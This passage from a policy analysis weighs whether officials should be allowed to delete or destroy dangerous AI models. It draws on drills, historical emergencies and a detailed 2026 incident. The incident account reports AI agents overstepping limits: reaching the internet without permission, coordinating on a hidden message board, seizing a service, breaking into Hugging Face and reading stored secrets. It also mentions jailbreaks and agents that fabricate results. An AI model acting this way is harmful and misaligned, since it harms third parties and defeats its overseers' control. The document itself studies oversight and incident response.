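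One option Vermeer considered for countering a system that has already spread around the world was to release specialised AI tools that would hunt it or compete with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunting AI would probably need as much freedom as the system it hunts, so a government would be releasing a second AI that it might not be able to recall. He also thinks these tools would be more useful after containment, because they cannot immediately cut off the electricity and networks that a rogue system needs.

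### Three questions for each stage

An exception for fast authority helps only if the harm can no longer be undone, every reversible step is inadequate and an irreversible step would work. The table covers these three conditions for each stage. Even if all three hold, the irreversible step may still not be worth what it destroys.

| Stage | Is the harm beyond recall? | Is every reversible step inadequate? | Would an irreversible step work? | Could an exception help? |
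|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: copying under way | No | No, if someone cuts the link in time | It would add nothing | No |
| Theft: complete copy on a machine officials can reach but not hold | Yes | Disputed | Probably, if it is the only copy | Perhaps |
| Theft: copy on the thief's own machines | Yes | Yes | Rarely, because of backups | Rarely |
| Leak: a few known holders | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Perhaps |
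| Leak: public copies in many places | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distillation: rival already has the transcripts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spread: still on the developer's machines | No | No | It would add nothing | No |
| Spread: a few outside machines | Yes | Disputed | Probably, if officials find them all | Perhaps |
| Spread: contained but not neutralised | Yes | No, while containment holds | Yes, but a court has time to order it | No |
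| Spread: many unknown machines | Yes | Yes | No known step would | No |

In the three rows marked "perhaps", the file or system has left the developer's control but is still in a few places that officials know about. An exception for "catastrophic AI incidents" in general would mostly cover stages where it could not help.

Timed drills could settle much of what is disputed. Existing exercises are of limited help because they test what people would advise, not how long each step takes. In the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues, players advised the president as a simulated National Security Council. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises and found a large gap in how participants understood the consequences of losing control. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers train regularly with their escalation procedures, and developers could time the steps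 during that training.

For theft, a test team could send a harmless file the size of a model's weights out of the developer's network without warning the staff. The developer would record *a* and *b* at several transfer speeds, including slow ones, and for transfers from each outside data centre that holds its weights. This would show how often the network is cut before the copy is complete, and so how often officials would have to deal with a complete copy.

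The rented server needs a different drill. Officials would telephone hosting companies in several countries at night and count how many could disconnect a particular machine within the hour. Investigators would then try to encrypt a test server holding dummy customer files while someone playing the renter tried to stop them. They would repeat the exercise, wiping the server instead of encrypting it, and afterwards check whether the encrypted files could be restored.

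To test the row about known holders, organisers could give a marked but worthless file to a few volunteers and secretly tell some of them to pass it on. Investigators would then try to find every copy, and their success would show whether seizing computers or deleting files can work at that stage. A similar drill for autonomous spread doesn't need an AI model. Organisers could run a harmless program on rented machines at several cloud companies, add new machines at a set rate, and see how many were still running after an hour.

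A few successful drills wouldn't prove much. If officials ran 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. Real thieves would also try harder than a test team, so the drills would probably understate how often the defenses would fail against them.

The encryption drill is the most likely to change the case for an exception. If investigators can lock a server as quickly and reliably as they can wipe it, the official in the example has a reversible way to stop the transfer. If they often run out of time or lose control of the machine, and the hosting companies don't answer the phone, wiping the disks may be the only step that works.

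## Whether the limit makes officials act too late

Even when a reversible step would work, somebody has to order it in time. Officials can respond late to an emergency because they are slow to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do or carry out the decision. Critics say the reversible-only limit slows officials down, but once an emergency has begun, the limit directly affects only the decision. To blame it for a delay, an investigator would have to show that somebody understood the danger, thought a permanent step might be necessary, and held back because the law forbade it or might forbid it.

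### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The most closely documented AI emergency so far happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test ran with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline that is often exact to the minute.

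| Date (UTC) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work on the models continues |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software service, which failed the night before | OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
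| 7 July | No new warning | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out, while OpenAI remains unaware |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity | Responders investigate, and begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
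| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
| 23 July | No new warning | OpenAI has locked down the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack, and of related research models |

Every step OpenAI needed to prevent the break-in was reversible. It could have paused the test on 27 June, or waited longer before restarting it in July. Even after the attack, it kept the internal research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) reported in late July that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it, all of which it can undo. Responders did wipe some compromised machines and delete accounts the agents had created, but this was mostly cleanup. Pausing the model on 27 June would have prevented the break-in, as would deleting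 it, so *s* − *r* in the rule for comparing two orders was close to zero.

OpenAI also wasn't bound by any emergency statute of the kind now before Congress. It owned the models and could have deleted them without anyone's permission, so a limit to reversible actions can't explain why stopping them took so long.

### Why the tests kept running

This was partly because the people making decisions did not know what their colleagues had seen. A different team had noticed the message board in late May, and the leaders of the 5 July response did not realize that the agents were working together. They treated the problem as compromised software, repaired it and resumed testing. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI was worried that it was a victim itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not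 learn of its own role until a week after the break-in.

The decision on 27 June is harder to explain, because the responders had already connected the suspicious activity to the test and the message board and still advised against stopping. OpenAI gives no reason. Its plan of action includes clarifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests staff were unsure who could make these decisions.

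Commercial pressure may also have mattered. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Nothing published shows that the on-call staff in June knew of this exchange, but their company had a release schedule, and stopping a test would have caused a delay.

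OpenAI also lacked a quick way to stop the tests. It is now building a tool that will let responders halt every test of a given type across the company, and another that will end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the first tests. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines running their test environment. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts had applied, it would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

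OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published the same day, says they "should" have. The second wording concedes more because it implies that staff had enough information to act at the time. The post also estimates that the company's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been applied to these tests.

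Hugging Face's response was also delayed. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators switched to an openly available model that they could run themselves. A government that plans to use AI in an emergency could easily face the same problem.

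### A pause that ended too soon

OpenAI took a reversible step before the break-in at Hugging Face when it shut down the compromised service on 5 July. It resumed the tests two days later. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. The shutdown failed because OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

Defenders of the limit like reversible steps because they are easy to correct, but they are just as easy to lift too early, especially for a company that is losing money while they last. A better remedy than a permanent step would be a rule that someone other than the team running the tests must approve a restart, after seeing an explanation of what went wrong.

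The incident also weakens the argument that people act sooner when they know they can undo a mistake. On 27 June, OpenAI would have lost little more than some testing time from a mistaken pause, and the on-call staff still didn't recommend one.

One company's delay can't show how officials would behave under a statute. An official would have lost no money by pausing OpenAI's tests, and so might have ordered a pause sooner. But an official would also have known less, because the signs in May and June were all inside the company. A government that had to wait for OpenAI to report them would probably have acted no earlier than Hugging Face did.

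Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's explanation of its delay. The company invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

### The Lord Mayor and the forty houses

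In other emergencies, people do seem to have hesitated because the step they needed to take was permanent. American lawyers' favourite example comes from *Respublica v. Sparhawk*, a 1788 case in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. During the Revolutionary War, the authorities had moved a merchant's flour out of Philadelphia to keep it from the British army, which captured it anyway. The merchant wanted the state to pay for the flour.

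Chief Justice Thomas McKean ruled against him, and cited the Great Fire of London as a case of officials respecting property too much in an emergency. In McKean's version, the Lord Mayor refused in 1666 to have forty wooden houses pulled down "for fear he should be answerable for a trespass", and half the city burned as a result. Pulling down houses to make a firebreak was the standard way to stop a large fire, since buckets and hand pumps could do little against one.

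If McKean's story is accurate, it is a good example of the emergency critics of the limit have in mind. The harm was spreading by the hour, no reversible step could stop it, and a permanent step had a real chance of working. The official knew all this and held back because he feared the legal consequences.

But McKean was telling the story 122 years later, to support a ruling in the government's favour. Samuel Pepys, a naval official who kept a diary, met the Lord Mayor around midday on the first day, about ten hours into the fire, and brought him an order from the king to pull houses down. The mayor replied that he was already doing so, but that people would not obey him and the fire was overtaking his men faster than they could work. The mayor may well have lost the early hours to fear of a lawsuit, but later he was short of time and labour.

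English law did not clearly forbid the mayor to act, either. In a 1606 case about saltpetre, the judges had said that people may pull down a house to save a town when the house next to it is on fire. He had a respectable legal defence for the step he was supposedly afraid to take. An official who is unsure of the law can hesitate as long as one whom the law forbids to act, so an exception for permanent steps would need to be clear enough to apply in the middle of the night.

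The story is also relevant to Gross's proposal, which relies on officials being unsure whether they will be forgiven. In McKean's account, the Lord Mayor was unsure whether he would be forgiven, and he let the fire spread.

### Seawater at Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the cooling of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Fire engines could cool them with fresh water until it ran out, then with seawater. But salt corrodes a reactor, so its owner can't expect to run it again. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had delayed using seawater because it wanted to protect its investment. The Japanese cabinet and parliament each set up an inquiry, and the evidence they gathered differs by reactor.

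Around noon on 12 March, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, told his staff to prepare to pump seawater into reactor 1. He gave the order to start at 14:54, when the fresh water had run out. An explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses and caused most of the delay before the crew could begin at 19:04.

About twenty minutes later, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the government was still discussing it. Officials there had asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. Yoshida quietly told his crew to carry on, then announced a halt over the video link to headquarters. TEPCO first told the public that pumping had stopped for 55 minutes, but later admitted that it had never stopped. According to TEPCO's later analysis, most of the fuel had melted before that morning, so starting the seawater earlier that afternoon would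 not have saved the reactor.

Reactor 3 is better evidence for the critics. According to the cabinet's inquiry, the crew had set up a seawater line on the morning of 13 March when a TEPCO colleague at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida. The colleague suggested using fresh water for as long as possible, since seawater would mean scrapping the reactor. Yoshida switched to fresh water, and pumping began at 09:25. The fresh water ran out at 12:20 and seawater did not start until 13:12, so for 52 minutes the fire engines pumped nothing into a reactor that was already badly overheated. Nobody can say exactly how much extra damage this did.

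No law forbade Yoshida to use seawater. The reluctance at reactor 3 came from the value of what he would destroy, and the confusion at reactor 1 arose because headquarters, the government and the plant all acted as if the decision were theirs. OpenAI had a milder form of that confusion in June. A legal limit that applied to Yoshida could have made both the reluctance and the confusion worse, because he would have needed a court's permission once the fresh water ran out. But a limit on officials would not stop an owner from sacrificing its own reactor or AI model.

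### Harm by acting and harm by waiting

Psychologists call it omission bias when people treat harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing. In a 1990 test for this bias, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would remove that risk but could itself kill some children. The participants stated the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept.

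Someone who only wanted the child to live would accept any risk from the vaccine below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5, so they counted a death from the vaccine as roughly twice as bad as a death from flu. The results were similar when participants imagined setting policy for large numbers of children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less so, or not at all, for deaths from the disease.

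An official who thought like this would need stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step, but that would not always change the decision. In the earlier worked case with the weak reversible step and the 15-day court, acting at once would prevent 124 units of expected harm, while waiting would prevent 43. Counting the damage done by either order double would raise the 43 to 86, so the official would still act. They would choose to wait only if they counted that damage almost three times. However, doubling it would raise the probability of a real alarm needed to justify acting from 8% to about 15%, so the official would wrongly wait whenever the probability was between those figures.

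Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed the evidence in 2003. They argued that the answer scale in the earlier vaccine studies could easily record reluctance to vaccinate but not the opposite preference, so scattered or careless answers would look like a bias against acting. When they asked different questions, they found no general preference for doing nothing. People instead chose based on which outcome they expected to regret more, and some expected to regret leaving a child unprotected.

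Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments that allowed for a bias toward either action or inaction. They still found omission bias on average, but participants differed a great deal, and some preferred to act. If officials differ in the same way, a government's response might depend heavily on who is on duty.

In 2020, Jamison, Yay and Feldman reran a classic study of moral judgement with 313 participants. The participants rated harm caused by acting as more immoral than the same harm caused by failing to act. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. But participants expected more regret after failing to act, the reverse of what older studies of regret had found.

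A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results on omission bias from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger when people judged somebody else's behaviour than when they made their own decisions. This suggests that officials may have more to fear from the public's omission bias than from their own. An official who expects voters to be angrier about a wiped server than about a stolen model has a reason to wait, even if the official thinks the two are equally bad.

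People also sometimes act when they should stay still. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks in football and found that goalkeepers dived about 94% of the time, although they would have saved more shots by staying in the middle. People expect a goalkeeper to dive, so one who stands still and concedes a goal looks foolish. After a frightening AI incident, the public may expect an official to do something drastic.

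None of these participants was an official with a legal duty, only an hour to decide and a career at stake. The experiments make it plausible that officials would be reluctant to destroy something, but they can't show how a limit to reversible actions would change that. The limit might make officials more passive, or it might help them act by removing the most frightening choice and leaving only orders they can later withdraw.

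### Tools, timidity and the missing records

Critics argue that the limit leaves officials with too few tools, makes them timid, and reflects the wrong priorities. The record supports the complaint about tools, but the missing tools were different from the ones the critics had in mind. OpenAI needed better alarms and a faster way to pause its tests, and legal permission to destroy its models would have provided neither. The Great Fire of London in 1666 required a permanent step, but nobody has yet documented an AI emergency like it.

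The evidence partly supports the complaint about timidity. McKean's story, the switch at reactor 3 and the experiments all suggest that some people hold back from permanent damage even when no rule forbids it. But this makes it harder to blame the limit for delay, because an official with full legal power might hesitate too. No case here shows that a ban on permanent steps makes anyone slower to take reversible ones.

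A timeline can't settle the complaint about values. The reluctant participants in the vaccine experiment counted harm from acting about twice as heavily as harm from waiting. A strict limit in effect gives infinite weight to the permanent harm an official would do, whatever the action might prevent. Few people would defend that as a moral principle, but a legislature could still adopt the limit because it distrusts officials, a reason that doesn't apply to parents deciding about a vaccine.

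Better incident reports could help settle whether the limit makes officials act too late. A report would need to give separate times for the first alert, when somebody understood it, the decision and the first effective step. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July gives only the first and last of these, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the five and a half hours was spent deciding. The report should also list the orders that responders considered and rejected, and who had the authority to give them. It should include the reasons written down at the time, because people who reconstruct their reasons weeks later tend to give ones that suit them.

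METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has listed 44 cases of AI agents defying their users, escaping from tests or fabricating results. Even if reviewers could reconstruct the decisions in all 44 and found no one who needed to take a permanent step and held back, the true rate of such failures could still be almost 7%, at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were a fair sample. That result would be only mildly reassuring for rare emergencies, and the companies in these cases are not under such a limit.

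An experiment could test the limit itself by giving officials the same emergency, such as the file on the rented server, and telling a randomly chosen half that they may order only reversible steps. The rest would also have a narrow power to order a permanent step. The organisers would time how long each official took to give any order, and run some sessions with a false alarm. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other gave an order within the hour, about 90 officials in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The RAND exercises were much smaller, and all the players worked under the same rules.

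## Mistaken and abusive uses of irreversible power

Giving officials the power to destroy things can prevent harm that hesitation would allow, but they can also destroy the wrong things. Before letting officials take irreversible steps quickly, a legislature needs to know how often they use such powers badly and how much damage they do.

In an honest error, officials believe something false about the danger or about what the law allows, and a better-informed reviewer might correct them. When officials act on a pretext, they know their stated reason is not the real one, so more information won't stop them. Someone who doesn't share their aims has to approve the order. A power can also widen gradually without any mistake or dishonesty, as officials use it in one case, then in a slightly different one, until it covers things the legislature never considered. Narrow wording and expiry dates are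 the usual protection against this.

### Denmark's order to kill every mink

Denmark was a leading producer of mink fur when the coronavirus reached its farms in June 2020. *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers* (Larsen, Fonager and colleagues, 2021) describes how the authorities escalated their response. They first killed the animals on three infected farms, then relied on hygiene, protective equipment and testing. After infections rose in September, they decided on 1 October to kill all mink on infected farms and on farms within 7.8 kilometres of one.

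Denmark had 41 infected farms that day and 207 a month later, so the number was doubling about every 13 days. At that pace, the virus would have reached all 1,147 farms in roughly another month, although outbreaks slow as fewer uninfected farms remain. People were also catching it from the animals. In North Denmark, 53% of the human samples that laboratories sequenced between 5 and 18 October contained mink strains.

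One variant, known as cluster 5, especially worried Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's institute for infectious diseases. Preliminary tests suggested that antibodies from people who had recovered from Covid-19 worked less well against it, so the vaccines then in development might also be less effective. On 2 November the institute's Kåre Mølbak warned that in the worst case Denmark could become a new Wuhan. But the institute had found cluster 5 in only 12 people and on five farms, and had last detected it in mid-September.

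Ministers met by video at 21:30 the next evening. According to the later inquiry, Minkkommissionen (the Mink Commission), they received their first papers at 20:12 and the last two attachments at 21:24. They decided to kill every mink in the country, including the breeding animals, although the papers had not discussed that outcome. Nobody at the meeting asked whether the law allowed it.

The law allowed mink to be killed only on infected farms and in the zones around them. Officials at the environment and food ministry knew this and raised it with other ministries on the morning of 4 November. The justice ministry worked on the assumption, without any professional basis, that the order was legal. It kept to that assumption when the environment and food ministry repeated its view shortly before that afternoon's press conference. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen then announced on national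 television that all mink had to die. The government also promised farmers a bonus of 20 kroner per animal for killing them quickly, which had no legal basis either.

Danish law already contained a written exception that allowed an irreversible step, killing mink, but only within zones defined by a distance in kilometres. Ministers went beyond that limit five weeks after they decided to start killing mink in the zones, and most of them apparently didn't realise they had.

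### An unlawful order that may have been necessary

Minkkommissionen reported in June 2022. It called the instruction to the authorities clearly unlawful and the press conference grossly misleading, but found that Frederiksen had neither known this nor intended to mislead anyone. It had no power to judge ministers' legal liability, but it found grounds for action against senior officials. *Retlig vurdering af Minkkommissionens beretning* (Henrichsen, 2023) puts their number at ten.

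Henrichsen, a retired law professor, argues that the officials made an honest mistake under pressure and that the commission treated them too harshly. He admits that his earlier public comments mean he is not impartial. In March 2023 the state's personnel agency recommended withdrawing the sanctions against three of the officials.

The term "honest mistake" fits the meeting on 3 November better than the days that followed. On 5 November the justice ministry accepted that the law did not cover all mink, and officials started work on a bill. Yet the next day the food agency wrote to every mink farmer, and the police issued instructions for officers who would contact them. The commission criticised ministries for failing to correct the false impression that farmers and the public had been given.

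Parliament had told the commission not to consider whether the cull was medically necessary. Frederiksen apologised to the farmers in 2022 but still defended the decision, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022).

The best argument for the cull is that milder measures had failed. Larsen and colleagues, who include Mølbak, blame that failure mainly on late detection. By the time a test found the virus on a farm, it had usually spread through the animals and infected people there. They estimate that 3 to 4 million mink caught the virus, compared with fewer than 300,000 people in Denmark. A population that large could have kept producing new variants, and nobody could have reversed the spread of one that evaded vaccines and reached other countries.

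On 5 November the government also locked down seven municipalities in northern Jutland. It lifted the lockdown two weeks later because infections had fallen and no new cases of cluster 5 had appeared. The government had ordered the cull and the lockdown in the same week on much the same evidence, but it could reverse only the lockdown. The improvement doesn't prove that the cull was unnecessary, since the cull may have contributed to it.

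It is also unclear whether parliament could have acted in time. A Danish bill normally takes at least 30 days to pass unless three quarters of members agree to speed it up. The opposition party Venstre refused to rush the mink bill, and parliament did not pass a ban until December. That would have been too late if infections had kept doubling every 13 days. But Venstre's leader had initially wanted to support the bill, and the party might have agreed if the government had asked before announcing the cull.

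### Counting the losses in Denmark

Sources disagree on how many mink died. DKNyt's *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel* gives an official count of 14 million before the cull, DW reports more than 15 million killed, and Larsen and colleagues put the population at about 17 million. Partway through the cull, 8.8 million had died on infected farms or inside the zones, where the law allowed the killing. The unlawful part of the order therefore covered at most about 5 to 8 million mink. Farmers would have killed most of these for their fur that winter anyway, so the main permanent loss was the breeding stock.

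The estimated cost of the cull grew after it ended. Henrichsen cited an estimate of about 20 billion kroner in 2023. By September 2025 the food ministry expected a total of 29.0 billion kroner, or about €3.9 billion (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2025). This includes 17.3 billion in compensation for closing mink farms and the businesses that depended on them, and 4.3 billion for demolishing farm buildings. The total also covers the lawful part of the cull, so exceeding the law cost less than the full amount.

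Farmers received compensation for their farms, but this did not bring the industry back. Nordsøposten reports that 1,246 farmers applied for money to close down, while only 13 asked for payments to stay dormant and perhaps restart. Some may have wanted to leave anyway, since mink farmers owed about 8.5 billion kroner. But those who hoped to continue would have had to start again with new breeding animals.

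### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US directive against Anthropic in June 2026 was about as sudden, but it left the models intact. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

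Anthropic may have had some informal warning. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the model, or bypass its safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the directive to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable to obtain information about conducting a cyberattack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that someone had also published a jailbreak on the social network X on 10 June.

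Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it seemed to consist of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The company said public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

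These accounts don't show whether the order was a mistake. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous tasks, and officials could not be sure how widely this one worked. The later settlement, in which Anthropic added a safeguard and the government lifted the controls, doesn't help much either. It could mean that the danger was real and Anthropic fixed it, or that the danger was minor and both sides wanted to end the dispute.

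A critic could also suspect that the June controls were a pretext, because in February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the warning had come from outside the government. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that companies besides Amazon had raised concerns. Amazon has mixed interests, since it develops AI models but also sells access to Anthropic's.

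The order's effects were also broader than its wording. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order barred only foreign nationals and did not require a general shutdown.

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Neither its statement nor Bove's account of the settlement included a figure for lost revenue. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable began to return the next day. Fable was not quite fully restored, because new safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and users complained that the safeguards also interfered with ordinary coding.

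### If the order had required deletion

If the government had ordered Anthropic to delete both models, the company would still have had its training code, data, older models and staff. It would also have had recent customer records from Fable, which it keeps for 30 days. Investigators could have searched those records for attacks, but they could not have rerun the jailbreak to see how much it revealed.

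If the models had been deleted, Anthropic could not have restored Mythos to the organisations that received it on 26 June, many of which use it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It also could not have tested a new safeguard on Fable. It would have had to train replacements, which would probably have behaved somewhat differently even with the same data and code, and needed new safety tests.

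The delay might have mattered as much as the expense. Raschka puts open models three months behind closed ones, so after six months of retraining, Anthropic might have returned with a model no better than one anyone could download for free.

A deletion order could have been justified if the danger had been great enough and no pause would have worked. But Anthropic had switched the models off within hours, so deletion would have prevented almost no extra harm. The exception would have needed to rule out deletion in that case even if the government was right about the jailbreak.

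### Emergencies that outlast their causes

American presidents' emergency powers offer a longer record of whether such powers stay narrow. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in effect. One, the journalist Becky Little writes, was the banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a president must name the legal powers that officials will use, and an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

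Presidents have found it easy to renew emergencies by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents had declared by 14 September 2001. President Trump renewed nine of them between August 2025 and June 2026. The oldest dates from 1979 and concerns Iranian government property. In 2018, the renewal of a 1995 emergency concerning Iran's oil industry came two months late, but the emergency continued.

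Presidents also expanded that same Iranian emergency six times between 2010 and February 2026. They declared six other emergencies to keep export controls in force, because the underlying statute kept expiring. The last of these, from August 2001, is among the nine that Trump renewed. Each export-control declaration may have been sensible, but together they turned an emergency power into a way to run an ordinary government programme.

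The list includes counterexamples. Presidents ended 23 of the 33 emergencies or let them lapse, although in some cases only because a new one replaced them. The FBI's malware-removal warrants have stayed narrow so far. Posner and Vermeule can also reply that a long emergency can be justified, since some threats last for decades.

Annual expiry is even less useful when the emergency is a pretext. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had declined to fund it. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* treats this as an arguable abuse. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" and argues that Trump's use of these powers exceeds that of earlier presidents.

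Most of the nine old emergencies involve sanctions, such as freezing property and banning transactions. A later president can lift these sanctions but could not undo the deletion of a model.

### Unlawful emergencies in other countries

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) gives a rough idea of how often governments break their own emergency rules. It compared 853 declarations of emergency across countries with the constitutions they were supposed to follow and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules.

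Bjørnskov and colleagues report that governments were also more likely to declare an unlawful emergency after political turmoil than after a natural disaster. This would be expected if governments were using emergencies as a pretext, because turmoil gives them more reason to want power over their opponents. But turmoil is also confusing, so honest mistakes may be more common too.

Two of the findings are discouraging for people who draft exceptions. Unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency and where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Requiring the extra approval may not have made governments behave worse, since a rule with more steps is easier to break. A government that skips a step acts unlawfully even if the emergency is genuine.

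Two of the three economists, Bjørnskov and Voigt, also studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After accounting for how many people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, particularly the power to suspend basic rights. They suspect that some governments use disasters for other purposes.

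The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which weakens that interpretation. If the powers themselves were causing deaths, the effect should have been stronger when governments could use them. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may handle disasters badly for other reasons.

These studies offer only indirect evidence about a power to destroy AI models. Whether a declaration was lawful does not show whether the government abused it or how much harm it did. The measure of emergency powers also leaves out ordinary statutes and the decrees that governments issue during an emergency, as *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* explains. An AI exception would almost certainly be in a statute, as the American national emergency powers are. The studies also do not separate reversible measures from irreversible ones.

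### Abuse of reversible powers

People who favour an exception can reply that governments also abuse reversible powers, which the limit won't prevent. The American emergencies support this argument, and the order against Anthropic might too. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its new models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The government has restored access to the models, but those commitments remain. They may be good for public safety, but an administration with worse motives could use such controls to extract favours.

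A pause may even put more pressure on a company than deletion, because officials can offer to lift a pause but have nothing left to offer once they have deleted a model. The threat of deletion would be stronger than either, though, because a company facing permanent loss within the hour might agree to almost anything. Officials can make that threat only if the law gives them the power to delete models.

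Officials would probably also use a reversible power more often, because each use seems less serious. In the worked cases, a pause did 5 units of damage and a deletion 60, so 12 needless pauses would do as much damage as one needless deletion. This risk of overuse is a good reason to limit pauses as well, but not to add a power to delete, since officials could still order pauses.

### How much abuse an exception could survive

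In the worked case with the weak reversible step and the 15-day court, each honest use of the power to act at once saves about 81 units on average, counting false alarms. Suppose that a share *u* of all uses are abusive and that each abusive use does *D* units of damage. The power does more good than harm if

(1 − *u*) × 81 > *u* × *D*.

The table shows how large *D* can be before the power stops being worth having. The ordinary cost of the irreversible step is 60.

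| Share of uses that are abusive | Most damage each abuse can do | Compared with the ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,539 | 26 times |
| 13% (the share of unlawful declarations) | about 520 | 9 times |
| 30% | 189 | 3 times |
| 50% | 81 | 1.4 times |

The exception can still be worth keeping at a high rate of abuse if abuse means that a company occasionally loses a model for no good reason. But a rate of 5% may be too high if abuse means that a government destroys an opponent's systems before an election. The 13% figure is only a placeholder, because an unlawful declaration of emergency is different from an abusive order to destroy something.

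A better estimate of how often irreversible orders are mistaken would need a fair sample of them. The Danish cull is well known because it went wrong, and the FBI publicised its malware removals because they went well, so neither is representative. Vets, food inspectors and fire officers regularly destroy property under emergency powers. Researchers could draw a random sample of their orders and record the evidence at the time, whether the danger was real, whether a milder step would have worked, and what the owner got back.

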